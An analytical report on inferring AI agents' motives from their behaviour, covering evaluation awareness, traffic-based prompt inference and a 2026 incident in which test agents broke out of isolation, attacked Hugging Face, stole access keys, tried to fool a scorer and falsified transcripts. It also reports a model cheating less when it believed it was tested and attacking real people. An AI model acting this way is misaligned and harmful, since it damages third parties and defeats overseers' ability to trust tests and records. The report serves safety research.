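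A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. Anthropic examined this with tools that read a model's internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company connected awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company says little or nothing about how those choices changed, so an outsider can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down, or by how much.

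A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

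An observer who had seen only the runs with the added line would have estimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate at about a fifth of its usual level. The line may have worked because the model wanted to avoid being caught, or because it took the line as a hint that the testers didn't want shortcuts. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its bad behaviour look less serious than it is. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns of the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in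 situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the thought that nothing around it is real.

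## What AI research agents' browsing reveals about their tasks

When a customer runs an AI agent on a home computer, the internet provider can see which sites the agent contacts, in what order, when, and how much data they exchange. It cannot see the agent's reasoning or commands, which researchers testing a model can often read. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, measured how much an observer could infer from these traffic patterns alone.

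Research agents split a user's question into smaller ones, search the web and write a report. Encryption hides the prompt, the search terms and the contents of the pages from someone watching the network traffic, but that observer can usually see which domains (site names such as epa.gov) the agent visits. In one study, the agents visited 70 to 140 different domains for each query.

### From a list of sites to a prompt

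The observer doesn't have other people's prompts, but can run a similar agent on its own prompts and record which sites the agent visits for each. Jeong and colleagues did this with 163 topics from public collections and kept 60 for testing. They gave a language model five examples, each a list of sites and the prompt that produced it, and asked it to write the prompt behind a new list. In one of the examples, the sites included a service for finding roofers and an architecture magazine, and the prompt asked about silicone roof coatings that keep a house cool.

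Giving the model five examples usually worked better than fine-tuning it (training it further) on all the available pairs. The model did fairly well even with no examples, so most of its skill came from what it had already learned about the sites' purposes.

To judge the reconstructions, the researchers had GPT-4 break each prompt down into what the user wanted to do, what kind of source this called for, and what it was about. GPT-4 then compared the original with the reconstruction and scored each kind of match from 0 to 1. These were the average scores for four agents:

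| Agent | Kind of task | Kind of source | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Researcher | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.480 |
| AutoGen | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| Browser-Use | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.390 |

The top row is the basis for the study's headline claim that an observer can recover over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a prompt. The 73% is an average similarity, not the share of prompts the observer got right. When the researchers asked a language model whether the two prompts would lead an agent to do the same task, the average for GPT-Researcher was 0.415. On that scale, 0.4 means "only loosely connected" and 0.5 means roughly the same topic with important differences. The observer could often tell what kind of thing the user wanted, but was much less reliable at identifying the exact request.

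The scores come from only 20 prompts per agent, and five for Deep Research, so small differences between scores mean little. GPT-Researcher probably revealed the most because it explored the most sites. Its scores changed little when open models that a user could run at home replaced the GPT models, at 0.735 for the task and 0.745 for the source. An observer using Gemma 3-4B, which is small enough for a laptop, still scored 0.675 and 0.670, so the observer didn't need a powerful model.

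### Hidden sites and decoys

An observer may see only some of the traffic, for example because many sites share the same hosting service. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with part of each list missing, and had a language model rate how useful the agent's report was at each level:

| Share of sites | Kind of task | Kind of source | Subject | Usefulness of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
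| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 8.54 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 7.65 |

Hiding four-fifths of the sites barely helped the user. We should expect this because all the visits came from one prompt, so the clues were correlated. A score of 0.35 isn't impressive, since an observer could get it from one or two sites, as the bottom row shows. Knowing when the agent made its visits didn't consistently improve the scores, but seeing full web addresses did, raising the score for the subject to 0.620.

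The agent can also make its task harder to infer by running decoy prompts on related topics. With five decoys, the study's six similarity scores fell by 29% on average, but the scores for the task and the source fell by only 27% and 20%. The agent can also rely on what its model already knows, or use a source such as Wikipedia, which hides the agent's purpose in the same way a bundle of data would.

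The researchers also tested what a week of browsing would reveal about the user. They had GPT-4o write queries for invented people, reflecting five of each person's 32 traits. After seven sessions, the observer typically got 12 to 14 traits roughly right, and 19 for the most exposed people. Two of the highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but an observer who guessed that everyone was insured and nobody was a veteran would probably have done well too. Decoys reduced the median accuracy for traits related to work by 24%, but had little or no effect on those related to personality and habits.

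In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) used even less information. They told browsing agents to behave like one of 15 kinds of user, such as a bargain hunter or a cautious reader, and trained a program to identify the kind of user from the sizes and timing of 1,000 data packets. The program chose among these 15 categories and a sixteenth for users who fitted none of the descriptions, and it was right about 84% of the time. If the categories are equally common, that accuracy requires the packets to provide at least 2.7 of the 4 bits needed to identify a category with certainty.

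### Why this doesn't yet reach a model's own goals

In both studies, the observer inferred something that a person had written into a prompt. Jeong and colleagues inferred the task a user had assigned and some of the user's traits. The task is the agent's immediate goal, and the agent's browsing doesn't show whether the underlying model pursues anything for its own sake.

The method could reveal a goal that a model acquired in training only if the goal changed what the agent looks up beyond what its task requires. The observer would also need examples of browsing labelled with models' true terminal goals. Nobody has a collection of these, although anyone can collect prompts and the browsing they lead to. Researchers could train models to have known goals, as Højmark and colleagues did when they trained models to please different people, but such models might browse differently from one that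 picked up the same goal by accident.

Another difficulty is that a goal from training, unlike a prompt, presumably stays the same in every run of a model, so an observer would have to compare different models, which differ in many other ways. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which encrypted traffic was enough to identify the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the models). A program that seemed to recognise goals might therefore only have learned to recognise models. An agent trying to hide something could also run its own decoys.

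### Do agents look up what is worth knowing?

The value of information precisely predicts what an agent will look up only if the agent chooses information by its value, which research agents often don't seem to do. In the table above, the report was about as useful with a tenth of the sites as with all of them, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that many visits add little. Some of those visits may still have been reasonable, since an agent can't know in advance which pages will repeat each other.

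The surplus visits did help the observer, though. Using all of the sites instead of a tenth of them raised the observer's score for identifying the kind of task from 0.610 to 0.770. An agent's searches can therefore reveal its task even when they are of little use to the agent, because it chooses on-topic sites.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, used a version of the game Battleship to test how well models choose questions. A player could ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions about where the ships were and fire up to 40 shots. Llama-4-Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. GPT-5 and the 42 human players rarely did this, and they asked about 8 questions per game. The two weaker models asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start.

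When a program chose the most informative of several candidate questions, almost no questions were wasted. But the two weaker models barely improved at hitting ships, apparently because they couldn't turn the answers into good shots. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to stop asking, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in about two-thirds of comparisons. So a model with a clear goal may still ask a poor question because it reasons badly.

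Knowing when to stop searching seems even harder. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes broke and returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents recognised 97–100% of a broken tool's results as useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only one of 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

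At any given step, an agent that learns from failure should be more likely to give up if it has just had a longer run of useless results. None of the four open models showed this pattern unless the researchers intervened. Claude Sonnet 5 was about 12 percentage points more likely to give up after a long run than after a shorter one, but it still often searched until it ran out of steps. When the researchers told the smaller models how many steps they had, the main effect was that the models answered on the last step. When the researchers doubled the limit from 8 to 16 steps, those models made about twice as many searches with a broken tool and did no better.

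This matters when using an agent's persistence to judge how much it values an answer. The cautious and sparing doctors stopped testing at different points because they feared different mistakes. These agents mostly stopped because of a deadline, so their stopping points reveal little about what they would lose by being wrong. A penalty for searching didn't fix this. With 0.05 points deducted per search and 1 point awarded per correct answer, the smaller models still waited for the deadline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of what it had found.

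Searching by default can be reasonable, because deciding whether to search also uses tokens. In one *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) test, a model answered each question twice from memory and searched only if the answers disagreed. Compared with always searching, this saved an average of 3,451 tokens before counting the trial answers, which used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. The success rate also fell by 1.87 percentage points.

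Models can learn to weigh what they might find against the cost of looking. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which a model could pay to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. In a single pair of runs, chosen as an illustration, the model before training identified the best option early but still inspected all 14, at a total cost of 134, and lost 40.71 overall. After training, it stopped after eight inspections costing 27, chose the same option, and made 66.29.

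An explicit rule can also help agents decide when to ask questions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents ask the user a question only when its expected benefit exceeded the burden of answering. In four areas, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

These skills may not carry over from one task to another. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), language models trained to imitate a program that asks the most informative questions showed no sign of improvement on a kind of task left out of the training. So an observer who has seen an agent search sensibly on one task shouldn't assume it will on the next.

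### Habits that hide a goal or look like one

Suppose again that goal 1 depends on statement A and goal 2 on statement B, so that looking up A normally favours goal 1 by 7.4 to 1. Suppose also that half the time, at random, the agent looks up A out of habit, whatever its goal. Looking up A then favours goal 1 by only 1.7 to 1. If the two goals were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of goal 1 after five such lookups should be about 13 to 1, but an observer who didn't know about the habit would put them at 22,000 to 1. Looking up B still favours goal 2 by 7.4 to 1, because the agent never looks up B out of habit.

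Language-model agents sometimes act without regard to their task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through a task, replaced its description with "xxxx", and told the agents they could ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol instead took another action in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a science environment and 94.6% in an online shop. In the household, it did so 99.7% of the time when the next step was obvious, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% of the time when there was a real choice to make. Carrying on may sometimes have been a sensible guess, since the agent could still see its earlier steps.

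Training seems to strengthen the habit. As Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on examples of completed tasks, the models gave less weight to the task description and more to what was in front of them. In most settings, they also became more likely to repeat an action that suited only the old task after the researchers substituted a new one. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. An observer therefore learns most about an agent's goal when the situation leaves several reasonable next steps open.

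Different models also have different habits. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), the most advanced models first scanned and measured their surroundings, then mostly moved around. Qwen3, given the same task, did little scanning and spent many of its early steps interacting with objects. An observer who didn't know they had the same task might have concluded that they had different goals.

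A habit can also look like a goal, as may be true of the searches for leaked answers that Gui described. Other habits can look like a desire for power, such as using an administrator's tool for a simple job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models choose tools with more access than a task needs, or switch to them after a temporary failure. *FORTIS* (2026) found similar patterns across model families and kinds of work, and traced some of them to misjudgment. When models had to deal with several items, they chose a tool with access to everything, although they could have used a narrower tool on each item in turn. If most models do this on most tasks, seeing one do it is weak evidence about that model's goals.

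### Resource choices under different goals

The most direct way to test whether an agent's choice of resources reveals its goals would be to give one model several goals, offer it the same money, computing power and data at the same prices each time, and compare what it takes. The goals must not mention the resources, or the test would only show that the model follows instructions. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, either with goals that researchers assigned or with goals from training.

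*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) comes closest. It tests how well an observer can infer an agent's motive from its actions. The agents, based on Llama 3.1-8B, played characters in a fantasy game, each with an assigned motive of wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed. Wealth agents were told that if something had value, they must have it, and safety agents that protective items were of the utmost importance. The agents therefore didn't have to work out which resources would serve their goals.

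*SysAdmin* (2026) has the same limitation. A language model judging its tests found power-seeking, which included acquiring resources, in 1.82% of ordinary runs, although human reviewers considered 11 of the 51 flagged cases harmless. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and resist being stopped, the judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), several models gathered energy in a simulated world without being told to survive, and moved in similar ways. This fits the convergence thesis, but an observer couldn't use it to tell the models' goals apart.

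The best evidence that agents choose resources for a purpose comes from the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who varied whether a shortcut was useful while keeping the agent's task the same. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in 0.5% if it didn't. In 74 of 83 reviewed cases where a model took a shortcut for the sake of its task, it had tried the official route first. Both findings suggest that the models chose whatever would finish the task. But shortcut use also depended heavily on the model. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of all the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

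## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: inferring motive from what agents looked for

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later had both a record of what the agents looked for and much of their private reasoning, so we can ask how much they could have inferred about the agents' motive from the record alone.

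The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To pass a task, an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow such an attack.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July and lasted until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

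### Two accounts of the motive

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. This was the natural motive to infer from what they had accessed. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face said that five customer datasets the agents accessed seemed related to such tests and their solutions.

Five weeks later, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research came to a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer (the program that marks the test) worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

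The agents can't have needed Hugging Face for the flags. Within hours of their first messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and one agent confirmed the method against a flag it had taken from its own target. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they didn't just hand them in. Like the German handlers with their "crusher" tank, they put a lot of effort into investigating something that didn't exist. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

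If the agents were looking for solutions, they must have wanted worked-out attacks that exploited the specified flaw and would pass the check they imagined. The other possibility is that they wanted to learn how the check worked so they could pass it without a real solution.

### How probable each fact is under each goal

Both goals would lead an agent to look for records of other runs of the test. A record might contain a successful attack to copy, but it might also show what the scorer looks at and what it accepts. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show which facts matter:

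| What the agent believes or does | If it wants a solution | If it wants to understand the scorer | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concludes that the scorer checks how it got the flag | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Keeps searching, though it can already produce the flag | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Looks for records of other runs, thinking its task can be solved | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 to 1 for a solution |
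| Looks for these records, convinced its task is impossible | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 to 1 for the scorer |

The agents' belief in the imagined check explains why they kept searching, but not what they were searching for, because it gave agents with either goal a reason to go on. Without that belief, either kind of agent would probably have handed in its flags and stopped.

The last two rows are alternatives with opposite implications, because what a search suggests about an agent's motive depends on what the agent already believes. An agent that thinks its task can be solved has good reason to look for somebody else's solution. An agent convinced that its task is impossible has little reason to, though it might still wonder whether another agent had found something it missed. Many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, which Wijk and colleagues give as a reason to think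 the scorer mattered more.

The 700 agents provide much less evidence than 700 independent agents would, because they read one another's messages and nearly all were copies of the same model. If the evidence from any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, all 700 would provide about as much evidence as two independent agents, and a ratio of 3 to 1 from one agent would grow only to about 9 to 1. Joining the attack also does little to distinguish one agent from another, because over 90% of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages before it started quickly joined in.

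### What the searches alone would have shown

According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded two private files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, from CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym that shares many of its tasks. An observer who saw only what the agents took could have inferred that their goal was related to the test, because an intruder looking for money would have had little reason to want these files in particular.

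It is much harder to tell which of the two candidate goals the agents had. If anything, the CyberGym files fit a search for solutions slightly better. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. This could point to the scorer, since some agents thought part of it might be hosted there, but code is also useful to any intruder who wants to get further in. They also collected many passwords and access keys, which would have helped with either goal.

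In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had. This is strong evidence that being stuck drove agents to the message board. But being stuck on a hard task makes both a stolen solution and a way around the scorer more useful. To tell the two goals apart, an observer has to know whether the agent thought its task was hard or impossible.

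Most of the facts that decide the matter came from what the agents wrote:

| Fact | How an observer could know it |
| --- | --- |
| They took test files, code and access keys | From their actions |
| They could already produce the flags | From their messages and reasoning |
| They thought the scorer checked how they got the flags | From their messages and reasoning |
| They thought their tasks were impossible | From their reasoning, with some support from past test results |
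| They hoped other runs would show how the scorer worked | From their messages and reasoning |

The pattern at Hugging Face alone would not have settled the question and would probably have misled an observer slightly. With the invented numbers, someone who started with even odds and assumed the tasks could be solved would put the probability that an agent wanted a solution at 57%, compared with 25% for someone who knew the agent thought its task was impossible.

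The agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's own systems was more revealing, though Hugging Face couldn't see it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to find out how the scorer worked. An agent that only wanted a solution would have had little reason to do this. At least 20% of the agents also showed clear interest in changing the records of what they had done, which is mainly useful to an agent that expects something to read them. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, the purpose was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

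One agent's calculations about such an experiment resemble a value-of-information problem. It first suggested planting something that would report on the scorer, and prepared a more ambitious version that might also have tricked the scorer. Shortly before finishing, it estimated that this version could help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk of spoiling its own result might be over 20%, and it then removed what it had planted.

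The end of the attack is less informative. Many agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended many of these runs, so the stopping point doesn't show what would have satisfied the agents. Another agent, which had organised much of the earlier work on the scorer, had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest because its helpers found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

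### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and list every reason each agent gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared computing systems or access keys | 66 |
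| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the first two reasons, so the list does little to distinguish the candidate goals. The finding about the main motive depends on a further judgment by the AI tools, which ranked the scorer first for about 60 agents and solutions or records first for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Some of the 30 may have wanted records to learn about scoring, which would make the true share of solution-seekers smaller.

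The classification could also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose 45 agents mainly wanted solutions and 45 mainly wanted the other thing, and the tools mislabelled a third of the solution-seekers but none of the others. The tools' counts would have been exactly 60 and 30. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so an error of that size is possible. The result still fits the rest of the evidence, including the agents' long efforts to trick the scorer before any of them attacked Hugging Face.

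A single motive may not explain the attack. Many agents had no clear idea how it would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. One of the main coordinators thought hidden records might contain a solution to its exact task, and that even failed attempts might hold new ideas that would help other agents.

The agents' private reasoning is probably better evidence of their motives than their messages to one another, which were often meant to persuade. For example, some agents pressed others to join risky experiments and had reason to exaggerate the benefits. In their private reasoning, the agents were often open about wanting to cheat. A search of the transcripts found no evidence that they had tried to manipulate this reasoning to fool the scorer, even though they wanted to change the record of their actions. The reasoning may still be incomplete, since a model may be unable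 to report everything that affects its choices.

### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files. The coverage seems good, because when they traced 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action that sent each one in 93 cases. They had based an earlier draft on about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the activity in the attack, and revised it substantially after OpenAI gave them more.

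Nobody could have read all this in six days, so AI tools did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. The tools made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the tools lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

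The agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed better falsifications. This hinders reconstructing what the agents did more than working out what they wanted, because the known falsified parts concerned commands and their results rather than private reasoning.

OpenAI had a good deal of control over the investigation. It set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers' private version had more than a hundred, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important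 to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

METR and Redwood Research took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. In a note on their independence, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They write that these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

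OpenAI's account is harder to check. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. This is a serious gap for inferring motive, because the two accounts differ most on that reasoning. OpenAI says it reviewed the reasoning extensively, so it may have had good grounds for emphasising solutions, but readers can't see them.

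### The grading code

Agents broke into some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. OpenAI, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

This comes closer than anything at Hugging Face to a choice that only one goal would explain. An agent trying to understand a scorer would want the grading code, and changing the settings suggests that the agent meant to use what it learned. But grading code sometimes contains the expected answers, so an agent looking for solutions might take it too.

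It is also uncertain how much these five agents reveal about the 700. OpenAI treats the activity against its own systems as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and attributes some of what happened on 19 July to a different unreleased model, whose agents reused material that earlier agents had left behind. If the five ran on that model, their choice is evidence that an interest in scorers was common among OpenAI's models at the time, but only indirect evidence of why other agents attacked Hugging Face eight days earlier.

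### What the agents may have wanted beyond that

In both accounts, the agents' next step after the immediate goal is passing the test. Settling the dispute between OpenAI and the investigators therefore wouldn't show whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake or for what it would bring later.

Persistence may explain the agents' behavior better than the pursuit of a score. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. In reviewing one training run, it also found that the model probed its surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often, and training had sometimes rewarded this. Convincing the agents that any correct flag would pass, then seeing which ones stopped, might have helped distinguish these explanations.

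A third possible motive, helping other agents, has some support. Some agents risked their own tasks for information that would arrive after they had finished, too late to use it themselves. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that if it had a good chance of passing. But several of these volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen their flags, so they believed they were risking little. One with a lot of working time left hesitated, then reasoned that its chance of passing was probably close to zero. The best evidence of a wish to help would be an agent that gave up a likely pass.

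Even that could have a simpler explanation. The main model had learned in training to collaborate, and some agents may have treated other agents' messages as instructions. Of the 100 agents that joined, a quarter mentioned an assignment from another agent.

The evidence of a plan to gain power over people is weaker. The agents gathered a great deal of access, but they could use it to pass the test. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from humans, whom an agent with long-term ambitions would have more reason to fear. Wijk and colleagues caution that their searches could have missed a few stronger cases.

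The agents sometimes refused a useful method. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for consent. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Since these agents were breaking into a company's computers at the time, the refusal is weak evidence of any general concern for people, but it does suggest that something besides passing the test affected their choices.

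In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during this test. This result fits a habit, or a misjudgment about what the task allowed, somewhat better than a fixed desire for access. But a model that suspected someone was watching might also behave better. Knowing how OpenAI trained the main model would help distinguish these explanations, but the company removed some of that information from the investigators' report.
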